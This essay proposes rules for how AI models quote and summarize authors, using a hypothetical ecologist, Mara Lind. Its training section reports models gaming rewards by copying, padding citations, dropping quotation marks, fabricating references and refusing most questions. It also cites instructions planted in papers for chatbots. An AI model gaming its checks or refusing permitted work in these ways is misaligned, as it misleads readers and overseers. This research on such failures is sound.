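A separate rule, "Do not lie", forbids misleading users, developers or third parties. A third party here is somebody the model might deceive, such as the council that later reads a user's report. Lind isn't deceived, because she knows what she wrote. The Spec comes closest to her complaint in its list of risks, which includes spreading inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person. That entry covers the harm an error can do to the person it describes, but it doesn't cover false praise, and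 OpenAI treats the harm as a risk to reduce.

The rule on creators is also stronger, because no user can override it. Truthfulness is a default that applies until somebody explicitly sets it aside, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. A user therefore can't tell the model to infringe the copyright in Lind's paper but may be able to tell it to misreport her, although using the result to deceive people may break OpenAI's usage policies.

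OpenAI has updated the Spec several times since then. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which the version of 29 October 2026 is built. One is care, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant professional norms. Care is a better basis for a duty to Lind than the rule on creators, because scholars and journalists already have norms about quotation. But Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) finds the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, so a new duty to the people whom models quote seems unlikely.

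Neither the constitution nor the 2025 Spec explicitly states a duty of accuracy to the person quoted or summarized. Both protect people from deception, and OpenAI's Spec also protects rights holders from having their work copied.

### What journalists' codes add

The Associated Press tells its journalists not to alter a quotation, even to correct the grammar. Reuters lets its journalists delete a redundant word or clause, but only if the sense stays the same. If Goodale was right that most journalists change quotations much of the time, practice is looser than either rule.

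The Editors' Code, which most large British newspapers follow, is broader and less exact. Newspapers must take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information, and must keep comment distinct from fact. They must also correct significant errors promptly and, where reasonable, offer a chance to reply. Corrections and replies matter most to people in Lind's position, because readers seldom know there was an error.

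A model needs something like a fixed rule for words in quotation marks and a standard of care for everything else it reports.

### A draft in three rules

| Rule | Wording | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Never present words as a real person's exact words unless they are. Copy them from the source and name it. Quote from memory only if the passage is so widely reprinted that recall is reliable. Mark every cut, insertion and translation. | Nobody. The only exception is writing that its eventual readers will recognize as invented. |
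| Fair account | When reporting what an author said, keep the limits and doubts that shape the claim. Keep your own inferences, corrections and criticisms separate from the author's views. | Users can choose the length, focus and tone, but they can't have the model credit the author with a different claim. |
| Source | If you haven't seen the source, or have seen only part of it or somebody else's account of it, tell the reader. Don't guess at the rest. | Companies can shorten the notice but not remove it. |

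The exception for widely reprinted passages follows an example in OpenAI's 2025 Spec about hashes, strings of characters that a program computes from a text. Like a quotation, a hash is wrong if one character is wrong. The Spec lets a model recite the hash of "hello" from memory because programming tutorials print it so often. For the hash of "gremlin", the model should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Similarly, a model may quote the opening of a famous speech from memory, but it should admit that it isn't sure of Lind's sentence and recommend looking it up.

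The same Spec contains a good and a poor example of quotation. In the good one, a user asks why the model won't write erotica. The model runs a search and quotes OpenAI's policy, giving the document's name and date and a citation. In the poor one, a user asks for a sample of extremist propaganda, and the approved answer quotes an antisemitic leaflet, identifying it only as from the 1930s. Nazi propagandists printed such things, but a historian couldn't check this quotation. Under the quotation rule, the model should find a documented leaflet or describe the slogan without quotation marks.

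The source rule fits OpenAI's ranking of answers, in which giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one, even if the wrong answer is hedged. By that ranking, "I couldn't open Lind's paper" is better than a wrong guess such as "I think Lind found that dams kill trout".

The rule also matters when the error comes from the user. Somebody who saw the line "Dams kill trout" on social media may ask why Lind wrote it. If the model explains what she meant, it confirms a fabricated quotation. It should say that it can't find the sentence in her paper or, if it hasn't seen the paper, that it can't confirm the quotation. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

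### Why quotation gets a strict rule

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules. They think rules make the most sense when errors have severe consequences, when judgment may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation.

A false quotation rarely does enough harm to meet the first condition, but it meets the other two. A model that has composed a sentence in Lind's style may have no reliable way to tell that the sentence isn't hers. And if the model could decide case by case, users would learn to persuade it to give unverified quotations, for instance by claiming that Lind had approved the line or promising to check it later. The rule is also easy to follow, since a model that can't verify a quotation can paraphrase instead.

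A strict rule for summaries would have much bigger drawbacks. "Keep every qualification" would make a summary of a 40-page paper almost as long as the paper. "Always give the sample size" would help in a summary of Lind but makes no sense for a novel, so the model has to judge which limits matter.

Telling a model to be fair isn't enough. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked models to avoid inaccuracies, most overgeneralized more. For grey areas like this, OpenAI writes lists of considerations for the model to balance. A list for the fair-account rule could include how many cases the author's claim covers, how sure the author is, whether the author is making the claim or only reporting it, and which point the author treats as the main one.

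Even a good strict rule can have bad effects. Askell and colleagues warn that training a model on a narrow rule may teach it a broader and worse lesson, such as that protecting itself matters more than helping the user. A model trained on a strict rule about quotation might stop quoting altogether, leaving readers with less evidence of what authors wrote. The model therefore needs to be given the reason for the rule, along with examples of both quoting well and holding back.

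There is also a case for publishing the rules. OpenAI argues that a clear public target helps people tell whether a model's behaviour is intended or a bug. If Lind can read the rule, she can complain that the model broke it, and the company can't answer that the model was working as intended.

### Invented, hostile and one-sided accounts

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases. The draft needs harder examples.

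**Parody and fictional dialogue.** If a user asks for a comic interview in which a trout questions Mara Lind, the model should write it, because nobody will take it for a transcript. A request for a believable remark by Lind about dams, for a satirical website, is harder. OpenAI's 2025 Spec approves a similar answer, which invents official statistics for a satirical article, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. That test considers only the user, and Alan Clark's case showed that readers can mistake a spoof for the real thing if the label isn't prominent. The model should therefore make the parody clear in the text itself, with a heading such as "An imaginary interview" or with jokes that no reader could take literally. If the user wants a plausible one-liner without either, the model can supply the line without Lind's name.

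**A hostile but accurate summary.** The draft allows a harsh summary such as "Lind looked at only two lakes, which is far too few to guide any council", because the number is right and the criticism is clearly the summarizer's. Authors can't prevent such criticism by printing instructions to chatbots in their papers, such as "describe this study as groundbreaking". Under OpenAI's Spec, models should already ignore instructions in documents they read unless somebody with authority says otherwise, and the fair-account rule should work the same way.

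**A one-sided summary on request.** A campaigner for dam removal asks for everything in Lind's paper that helps the campaign. OpenAI generally wants its models to argue any side of a question when asked. A model can do so here without misreporting Lind if it builds the case around her finding, "Trout returned to two lakes after a dam came down, as Lind found", but it can't write "Lind supports removing dams", because she took no such position.

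The difficult part is deciding whether to include Lind's warning. In a leaflet for a town with cool lakes, the model could leave it out, since the words "two lakes" already limit the finding. In a leaflet for a town in a warm valley, the same sentence would present Lind as supporting something she doubts, so the model has to keep the warning. If the campaigner refuses to include it, the model can still make the argument without her name or her study.

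### Softened and translated words

**Softening an offensive passage.** Suppose Lind wrote on her blog, "Anyone who stocks a lake with hatchery fish is a vandal", and a teacher wants a gentler version for a class. The model can write that Lind condemned stocking in insulting terms, which leaves out the insult but still shows how strongly she objected. "Lind has some concerns about stocking" would be false, even though it makes her look more reasonable. The model also can't change "vandal" to "careless person" inside quotation marks. It can offer a rewritten passage if it labels the passage as adapted, so that pupils know the mild wording isn't hers.

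If Lind herself asks, the model can help her soften her own draft as much as she likes. But if she wants a summary of the published post to sound milder, the model should report what she published and add, if it is true, that she has since withdrawn the insult.

**Translation.** A model can put a translated sentence in quotation marks if it states that the words are a translation and who made it. It should use a published translation where a good one exists, and take the most care with small words. Suppose Lind tells a German newspaper that the trout "dürften zurückkehren", which means they will probably return. "The trout should return" is a common translation, but in English it could also mean that Lind wants them back. A careful model would choose "will probably return", and could also give the German if the user's question depended on how sure she was.

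### Authors who object, have died or have no name

**An author who rejects a reading that the text supports.** A columnist reads Lind's paper as a reason for towns in warm valleys to keep their dams. Lind objects that she was writing only about trout and that there are other reasons to remove a dam. The columnist's inference is sensible, so the model can report it, but it should credit the columnist and not write "Lind argues that warm towns should keep their dams". If the model knows about Lind's objection, it should mention it, but it doesn't have to leave out the columnist's reading because of it.

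The same rules should apply after an author's death, though partly for different reasons. Probably nobody can wrong John Donne now, but readers still need his real words, and he can't correct a false line. People also attribute invented quotations to the famous dead. Websites credit Albert Einstein with many sayings that nobody has traced to him. If a model finds one of them on a hundred websites, it should tell the user that people often attribute the saying to Einstein, but that this is almost no evidence he said it. Heirs should be able to report a misquotation but, like living authors, they shouldn't get a veto over interpretation.

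**An anonymous forum post.** Suppose an angler who posts as "TroutDad62" describes catching fish in one of Lind's lakes. A username can carry a reputation, so the model shouldn't misquote him. Misquotation is also a problem when posts have no name, because models often summarize a discussion with a sentence like "One user complains that 'the lake is basically dead.'" If no post contains those words, the quotation is fabricated, even if ten people expressed the same opinion. The model should instead write that several users thought the lake had few fish.

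An exact quotation can harm the person quoted. If somebody describes an illness on a forum, anyone who sees the exact words can paste them into a search engine and find the account. OpenAI's rule on privacy covers sensitive information even when it is already online. The model should paraphrase such a post and leave out the username. This doesn't conflict with the quotation rule, which forbids false quotations but never requires a model to quote.

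### When copyright limits prevent exact quotation

Developers have good reasons to stop their models from reproducing long passages, as the *GEMA* judgment showed. They can train a model to decline, or run a filter that blocks an answer if it shares too many consecutive words with a protected text. Both lead the model to paraphrase more, and paraphrasing is more likely than quoting to change what an author meant.

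Suppose a filter blocks any run of more than 15 words. Lind's sentence has 23, so the model can't quote it whole. The first 14 words, "In the two lakes I studied, the trout returned after the dam came down", pass the filter on their own, and so does the nine-word warning that follows. A model that starts at the beginning and quotes as much as it can will leave out the warning and misrepresent her.

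It would do better to paraphrase the finding and quote the doubt, which takes seven words: trout came back to both lakes, but Lind "would not expect this in warmer water". Paraphrasing can easily distort an author's hedges, and they are usually short, so they are the best thing to quote when few words are allowed.

A filter can also lead a model to misquote a source. If developers penalize the model for matching the source's wording, it may learn to change "returned" to "came back" but keep the quotation marks, which gets past the filter. Under the draft, a model that changes the words has to remove the marks. Swapping a few synonyms is also poor protection against a copyright claim. The model should fully restate the point in its own words and tell the reader where to find the original.

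#### What the law allows

Copyright law allows more quotation than a word limit suggests. Article 10 of the Berne Convention permits quotations from published works if they follow fair practice and are no longer than their purpose justifies. The quoter must name the source, and also the author if their name appears there. These conditions suit the draft because they favour short, attributed quotations.

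The treaty sets no word limit, and no length is always safe. In 1985, the US Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation*, a magazine that had printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's book-length memoirs, partly because the memoirs were still unpublished and the magazine had chosen the most important passages. In *GEMA*, 15 words of a lyric were enough for copyright protection.

The Munich court didn't think a model could have a purpose in quoting, so a cautious lawyer might tell a company to quote less in Germany until the appeal ends. But a court could reasonably look at the user's purpose instead. GEMA's lawyers had asked the model for the lyrics themselves, whereas a council that asks how sure Lind was about warmer water has a purpose that seven of her words serve better than a paraphrase.

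#### Whose interests the limit serves

If Lind signed her copyright over to a journal, a limit on quotation protects the publisher. Quoting her exactly protects her, and a single sentence is very unlikely to cost the journal a sale, so their interests conflict less than they might seem to. Twenty-three words are about 0.3% of an 8,000-word paper but 11.5% of a 200-word song, where they may be the part everybody wants. A filter that only counts words treats the two alike. Developers could set a lower limit for lyrics and short poems and a higher one for long factual works, and let a model quote a full sentence where cutting it would change its meaning.

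OpenAI's lyrics example fits this. In the approved answer, the model declines to give the full lyrics and offers to analyse the song's themes. The example doesn't rule out quoting a line in the analysis, and doing so would probably be better for the songwriter, since readers could compare the interpretation with some of the words. The rule on creators makes most sense as a ban on replacing a work that still allows short quotations when discussing it.

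The limit should also be looser when the user has supplied the text. OpenAI lets its models translate or summarize some sensitive material that a user pastes in, partly because the user already has it and the model adds little risk. OpenAI confines this exception to restricted and sensitive content, but the reasoning also applies to quotation. If a user pastes in Lind's paper and the model quotes three sentences back, the user gets no text they didn't already have. The model is also much less likely to misquote the paper when it has the text in its context.

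Some texts lose too much in any paraphrase. The user may be asking about the exact wording of a poem, a legal definition or a politician's apology. If a limit prevents the model from quoting the whole passage, it should quote the phrase that matters most to the question, link to the rest and say that it has left something out. Otherwise the reader may assume the paraphrase covers everything the author said.

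A paywall creates a different problem because the model may not have seen the article. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a 2020 news story about COVID, and the model declines to bypass the paywall but offers to help with information from that time. That is a good answer if the model makes clear that this information doesn't come from the article. If it describes the early pandemic in general terms and lets the user believe the journalist reported this, it breaks the source rule even if it copies nothing.

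## Training a model to follow the rule

A developer can put the three rules into the instructions that a model reads before each conversation. This is easy to do, but Peters and Chin-Yee found such instructions unreliable when they asked models to be accurate. To change the model's habit, a developer can train it on written principles, reward answers that pass automatic checks, or have software copy the quotations so that the model only chooses the passage.

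Researchers have worked much more on citation than on quotation. Schreieder and colleagues found that only 13% of the 134 papers they reviewed dealt with quotation, and that reinforcement learning was rarer than training on example answers. Their search ended in February 2025, and many of the most useful experiments are newer.

### Drafts, criticism and ranking

In 2022, Anthropic described constitutional AI, a method for training a model on written principles. Anthropic used it to make a chatbot less harmful, but a developer could apply the same steps to the author-integrity norm.

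The developer collects requests such as "What did Mara Lind find?", each with the source attached. The model drafts an answer, perhaps "Lind shows that removing dams brings trout back." Software then prompts the model to criticize the draft against the fair-account rule. A good criticism points out that Lind studied two lakes and doubted that her finding would hold in warmer water. The model rewrites the answer accordingly, and the developer trains it on the rewritten answers.

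Next, the model writes two answers to each request, and a model acting as judge picks the one that follows the rule better. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The scores predict the judge's choices:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If a careful summary of Lind scores 2 points higher than a sweeping one, the reward model predicts an 88% chance that the judge will prefer it. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more probable.

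Written principles can cover faults that are hard to test for with code, such as changed emphasis, and they can include the reason for a rule. But a model that writes sweeping summaries may also approve of them when it acts as the critic. The developer can reduce this problem by giving the critic the list of considerations for the fair-account rule.

A judge may also give higher scores to answers that merely look well sourced. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, built a deliberately naive scorer that checked only surface features of citations, not whether the cited works existed. Naboulsi used it to compare base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions, which have been further trained to act as assistants. The post-trained versions scored higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

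In the same study, asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in post-trained models but not in most base models. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi doesn't conclude that rewards caused this, because a model that simply obeys a request for sources would behave the same way. Still, a judge that never looks up references could easily teach a model to invent more references.

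No published experiment seems to have trained a model on principles about authors, so it is unclear how well this would work.

### Rewards that a program can compute

Reinforcement learning can also use a program instead of a judge. The model writes several answers to the same request, the program scores each one, and training makes the better answers more probable. Many recent experiments use a method called GRPO, which compares each answer's reward R with the others in its group:

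advantage of an answer = (R − average R) ÷ standard deviation of R

If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training pushes the model toward the first two answers and away from the others.

#### Quotation

The obvious reward for quotation is an exact-match test:

R(quotation) = quotations found word for word in the named source ÷ all quotations in the answer

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, used a looser measure to train models to reproduce Wikipedia from memory. It counts overlapping strings of 25 characters:

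R(overlap) = strings that appear in the trusted texts ÷ all strings in the answer

Researchers had Llama 2 7B, a small model, answer each question several times, then trained it to prefer the answers with more overlap. On questions that people had typed into Google, the average score rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. Scores on four tests of general ability fell by less than two points each.

A model can get a high overlap score and still misquote. Suppose the trusted texts included Lind's paper, and a model reproduced her sentence without the word "not", which reverses her prediction. Of the 91 strings in the altered sentence, 68 would still match, so it would score 75%, while an exact-match test would give it 0. The trained model also mixes Wikipedia's wording into its own sentences without quotation marks, so readers can't tell whose words they are reading. The method also depends on text the model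 has memorized, which makes it a poor way to quote one ecology paper.

#### Paraphrase

For paraphrases and summaries, the usual reward is the share of supported claims or sentences, with a second model as the judge.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, found a way to avoid the second model. They generated 10,000 short questions with known answers, each with a passage to read. Some passages contradicted common knowledge, so the model could answer correctly only by following the passage. This is good practice for reporting Lind's doubt about warmer water when most of the training text is optimistic. The reward adds three scores, each 0 or 1:

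R = correct short answer + useful long answer + correct format

The program scores the long answer by removing the passage and checking whether the model can still answer the question from the long answer. If the question was "Where does Lind doubt that trout would return?", a long answer that omits her warning would fail.

This training raised the average score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 47.7 to 70.3 across 11 tests. The share of its news summaries with no unsupported statements rose from 64.2% to 74.4%, so about a quarter still contained at least one. GPT-4o scored 80.7% on the same measure without the training.

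#### Citation

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, scored each sentence and each citation separately. Their reward for citations was:

R(citation) = 0.2 × (supported sentences − unsupported sentences) + 0.2 × (relevant citations − irrelevant citations)

Answers also earned a reward for including the known key facts. The researchers first trained Llama 2 7B on answers by ChatGPT, then on these rewards. On questions that need an explanation, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 49.7% to 60.9%, and the share of citations that helped support their sentence rose from 45.7% to 60.2%. ChatGPT at the time scored 50.9% and 47.6% on the same measures.

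Huang and colleagues inspected 30 answers by the trained model and found that 63% of the remaining citation errors were misreadings of the cited passage. Their percentages imply only 19 errors in total, so the figure is rough. But it suggests that the model learned to link to the right page before it learned to report the page correctly.

A citation can also point to a source that the model didn't use. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned the test for this, removing the cited text and looking for a change, into a reward:

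R = log P(statement | cited sentences only) − log P(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

If the model gives a statement a probability of 0.4 based on the cited sentences alone and 0.1 based on everything else, the reward is log(0.4 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.4. The software generated ten possible citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. Training on these choices and then selecting again raised a combined score for citation precision and recall from 73.8 to 79.1.

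This reward improves the citation but not the statement. "Lind shows that removing dams brings trout back" could score well with a link to her sentence, even if it overstates what she wrote, because the model would be less likely to write the claim without having read that sentence. The developer therefore also needs the entailment test.

### Letting software copy the words

Software can prevent a model from misspelling quotations by restricting which words it can write. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answered questions with a claim and a supporting quotation from a web page. Once the model marked the start of a quotation with a special symbol, the software allowed only words that continued an exact passage in the retrieved page. After "In the two lakes I", for example,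 the only possible next word would be "studied".

This restriction made every quotation exact, compared with about 75% without it after the model's first round of training. Human raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers to factual questions both plausible and supported by the quotation, and 67% of its answers to questions that needed an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

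Menick and colleagues warn that an exact quotation can still be misleading evidence. GopherCite made misleading quotations more likely by writing its claim before finding a quotation for it. For the claim "Removing dams brings trout back", it could have quoted Lind's sentence and stopped at "down". A developer can have the model choose the passage first and make the software copy whole sentences. This produces longer quotations, which a copyright filter may block.

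Anthropic introduced a commercial version, called Citations, in January 2025 for developers who build products on Claude. The developer supplies the documents, and the software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. As Claude writes its answer, it attaches pointers to the sentences it relies on. The software uses each pointer to copy the cited words directly from the document. Chuang and colleagues report that their much smaller model came close to the feature's results.

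Anthropic guarantees that each pointer leads to a real place in a supplied document, so the extracted text can't be a fabricated quotation. The software extracts whole sentences by default, so Lind's finding would come with her warning, which is in the same sentence. If she had put the warning in the next sentence, the model could leave it out.

The guarantee doesn't cover the sentences that Claude writes itself, which may misstate the extracted passage or put altered wording in quotation marks. The feature also can't detect that a document is only a press release, or that Lind is quoting somebody she disagrees with. It can only quote documents that someone has supplied, so it doesn't help when a model answers from memory.

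### How a model can score well and report badly

Training makes a model better at earning its reward, whether or not its reports improve. Suppose Lind's paper makes ten points. One answer makes ten claims, eight of which are correct and cover eight of her points. Another makes three safe claims, such as that Lind is an ecologist, and leaves out her finding. A third keeps only the eight correct claims from the first answer, and is the best of the three. The table compares all three answers.

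| Reward | Eight of ten claims correct | Three safe claims | Only the eight correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of supported claims | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All or nothing: 1 if there is no error, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plus or minus 0.2 for each claim | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Harmonic mean of precision and coverage | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

When answers are scored by their share of supported claims, the best answer and the emptiest one get the same score, and both score higher than an answer with two errors. Since safe claims are easier to write, training will tend to produce them.

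An all-or-nothing reward has the same fault. If each claim has a 95% chance of being correct, an answer with ten claims passes about 60% of the time, and one with three passes about 86% of the time. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a reward that penalizes any incorrect content, and reports fewer errors with no general loss of quality. Its models also learned to express uncertainty when they weren't sure. That is good for Lind if the model doesn't have her paper, but less good if it has it and expresses uncertainty to avoid a penalty.

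Adding up points for each claim removes the incentive to shorten answers but rewards padding. Twenty trivial claims would earn 4.0, more than any answer in the table.

The harmonic mean is harder to exploit, because it stays low if either precision or coverage is low:

F = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) tested this for topics in summaries. Training models only on precision or only on coverage reduced the other, while training on the harmonic mean of the two gave a better balance. The drawback is that somebody has to list and weigh the points in each source.

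#### Detail that nobody asked for

When a question has no source attached, nobody can list everything that a good answer should cover. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, reward the number of correct claims instead:

R = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

F is the number of claims that a web search supports, T is the total number of claims, and λ and μ are weights. With λ at 0.1 and the last term left out, the fuller answer, with eight of its ten claims correct, scores 0.95, while the answer with three safe claims scores 0.89.

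The last term is there because an early model could satisfy the first two with facts that didn't address the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. With all three terms, unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points over six tests, while the number of correct claims rose by 23%. But like FActScore and SAFE, this reward measures agreement with outside material rather than with the author.

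#### Copying and refusing

A model can also raise its faithfulness score by copying, since a source supports its own sentences. Human checkers of one set of answers found that 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported, against 1.9% of copied ones. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, express the incentive as a formula:

R = s(own) + ρ × (s(copied) − s(own))

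Here, s is the share of each kind of sentence that is supported, and ρ is the share of the answer's sentences that are copied. With the human checkers' figures, a model that copies nothing scores 0.88. If it copies 70% of its sentences, it scores 0.95 without being any better at paraphrasing.

They then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from 2026, to see whether this would happen. The test used ambiguous questions with several correct short answers.

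| Training | Faithfulness reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Refusals | Correct short answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for moving away from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

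The plain reward almost reached its maximum while the answers became much worse. The penalty for copying stopped most of the copying, but the model then refused nearly two thirds of the questions. Two thirds of its sentences were so empty that they needed no evidence, like "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

Copying an author's sentences represents her more accurately than a bad paraphrase does. But if the model omits quotation marks, it presents her sentences as its own, and even with them, copying may breach copyright. Refusing avoids misreporting her, but then the reader doesn't learn what she found.

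Pham and colleagues propose giving credit to single sentences instead of whole answers:

credit = (1 if not copied) × (1 if it says more than the question) × (degree of support)

A sentence that fails any of these tests scores 0, so copying and empty sentences no longer raise the score. Training also compares each sentence with all the others the model wrote for the same question. Across four models and five sets of questions, the error rate in the models' own sentences typically fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Two model judges rated the answers about as good overall as those of the untrained models.

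This remedy works against the author-integrity norm because it treats an honest quotation as copied text and gives the model no credit for it. To avoid this, the developer would have to exempt quotations that are marked, short and exact. The remedy also doesn't address omissions, since a model loses no credit by leaving out Lind's warning.

A reward in *SUMONE* (2026) could help with omissions, although its purpose is to compress the working notes of AI agents. The software hides parts of the original, has a model reconstruct them from the summary and checks the result:

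R = average of (recall + precision) over the hidden parts − λ × summary length ÷ maximum length

If the hidden part is "though I would not expect this in warmer water", a summary that omits Lind's doubt scores badly. But every hidden part counts equally, so omitting the description of her nets could lower the score as much.

To discourage refusals, *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) trains on pairs of contexts, one with enough information to answer the question and one without. The model earns a reward for answering in the first case and for abstaining in the second. When the information is there, even a wrong answer scores higher than no answer. This ranking is bad for authors, because a model would score higher for misreporting Lind than for admitting that it can't tell what she meant. The paper also tries a version that penalizes wrong answers and abstentions equally, which would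 suit the norm better.

#### Dropping the quotation marks

If four of the five quotations in an answer are exact, the exact-match reward is 0.8. A model can raise it to 1.0 by removing the quotation marks from the false quotation and keeping the sentence, as the Delaware lawyer did. It can also stop quoting altogether, which makes the score zero divided by zero, so the program needs a rule for that case. Counting it as a perfect score gives the model no incentive to quote, while counting it as a failure trains the model to put quotation marks into answers that don't need them.

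A better approach is to penalize every false quotation, and to reward exact ones only when the user has asked for the author's words and the source is available. The program should also apply the entailment test to every statement that names an author, with or without quotation marks. This takes more computing, and it brings back the checker errors that the exact-match test had avoided.

#### Citations that look right

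Citation rewards have similar problems. When Chuang and colleagues trained a model on their selected citations without controlling for length, its average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, and its precision on one test was 62.9%. They controlled for length by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training examples, so that length no longer indicated which citation was better. With this control, the average citation still grew, but only to 105.7 tokens, and precision was 82.3%.

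Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately used a bad reward to see what would happen. They trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded longer answers with more citations and legal terms. The share of answers that gave a clear yes or no in the required format fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. A length limit may have caused part of the drop, because the answers grew until they hit it and the yes or no came last. Every case name they extracted from the trained model's answers passed a check of its form. Such a check doesn't show whether a case exists, so a developer has to look up each reference in a database, which takes time and may wrongly reject works too obscure to be listed.

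### Whether a duty to authors would generalize differently

A reward gives the model a number but no reason. If "Lind shows that removing dams brings trout back" scores 0, the training is the same whether the developer wanted to protect the council or Lind. A duty to authors can affect the model only if the developer writes it into the principles or includes examples in which serving the reader and reporting the author correctly require different answers.

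There is some reason to expect it would matter, because factuality and faithfulness are separate skills. Si and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered 96.3% of one set of factual questions correctly from memory, but only 47.5% when it had to follow a passage that contradicted what it had learned. A model trained only to be right about trout could therefore keep replacing Lind's doubts with corrections and attributing those corrections to her.

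Training on faithfulness should reduce that, but it might not help when a user asks for a catchy line that Lind never wrote, because there is no source to be faithful to. A model that has learned that it owes Lind something too might refuse to put her name on the line, even if its training contained no such request. It might also overgeneralize and soften criticism of authors or repeat their abstracts. Askell and colleagues' warning about the broader lessons of narrow training applies here too.

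No experiment has compared training on a duty to authors with training on accuracy alone, though one would be fairly simple to run. A developer could train three copies of a model on the same requests and the same approved answers. The first copy would read that misreporting is wrong because it misleads readers, the second would read that it also wrongs the author, and the third would get no explanation. The developer would then test all three on situations not covered in training, such as the catchy line, a flattering prediction that Lind never made and a summary that only software will read. The developer would also request a harsh review of her paper to check whether any copy had become too deferential. If all three behaved alike, the duty could still determine who is entitled to complain, but there would be no reason to include it in the training.

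## Auditing whether a model follows the rule

Even if a company publishes the three rules and trains a model on them, Lind won't know whether its chatbot misreports people like her. A university library, a press council or a group of publishers could find out by asking the chatbot several hundred questions about real authors and comparing the answers with the sources. They would first have to decide what counts as an error.

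### A list of errors to look for

The broadcasters who studied news answers in 2025 published a list of errors with their results. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC helped write, describes 38 ways an answer can fail. These are the most relevant to the author-integrity norm:

| Error in the toolkit | Example from the study | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated quote | Gemini quoted a description of Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", which its source didn't contain | Quotation |
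| Altered quote | ChatGPT had Justin Trudeau denounce a "stupid trade war"; he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do" | Quotation |
| Wrong speaker | ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with words spoken by his economy minister | Quotation |
| Missing detail | ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events; the researchers had enough data to study only 29 | Fair account |
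| Wrong attribution of opinion | Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics | Fair account |
| Unverifiable sourcing claim | Gemini wrote "according to CBC News" but linked to no CBC page | Source |

Many of the other errors mislead readers without misreporting an author, such as citing a 2006 article about a vaccine trial as if it were current. An audit of the norm can ignore these. It should also check for quotations that use the author's real words but stop before an important condition, an error the toolkit doesn't list separately.

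The EBU asks whether an omission makes the answer inaccurate or misleading. Under the norm, the auditors must also ask whether it changes what the author seems to have claimed. In the weather example it does, because the researchers found an effect in 25 of the 29 events they could study, and ChatGPT's omission made this strong result look weak.

Auditors should check quotations and paraphrases together, because a chatbot can do well on one and badly on the other. In the 2025 study, EBU found significant problems with quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained any, and smaller problems in another 28%. Copilot had the lowest rate of significant problems, 4%, so an audit that checked only quotations would have ranked it first. But it also quoted least often, and 23% of its answers had significant gaps in context, compared with 10% to 13% for the other three assistants.

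### Checking quotations with a program

A short program can do most of the work on quotations:

1. Extract every passage in quotation marks, along with the author and source that the answer names.
2. Normalise the punctuation in the quotation and the source. Treat curly and straight quotation marks alike, rejoin words split at line ends, and ignore capitals and extra spaces. Leave the words and their order alone.
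3. Search the source for the passage. If the quotation contains an ellipsis or square brackets, search for the parts in order.
4. If there is no exact match, find the closest passage and compute the edit distance, the smallest number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn one passage into the other.
5. Send every inexact match to a person. Also send exact matches that begin or end in the middle of a sentence, or that appear inside quotation marks in the source.

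Dividing the edit distance by the length of the passage makes long and short quotations comparable:

similarity = 1 − edits ÷ words in the longer passage

The table shows how this would work for six quotations that a chatbot might credit to Lind.

| Quotation | Edits | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her whole sentence | 0 | 1.00 | Exact, so nobody needs to review it |
| Her sentence with "that" for "this" | 1 | 0.96 | A reviewer marks a harmless alteration |
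| Her sentence without "not" | 1 | 0.96 | A reviewer marks a reversed meaning |
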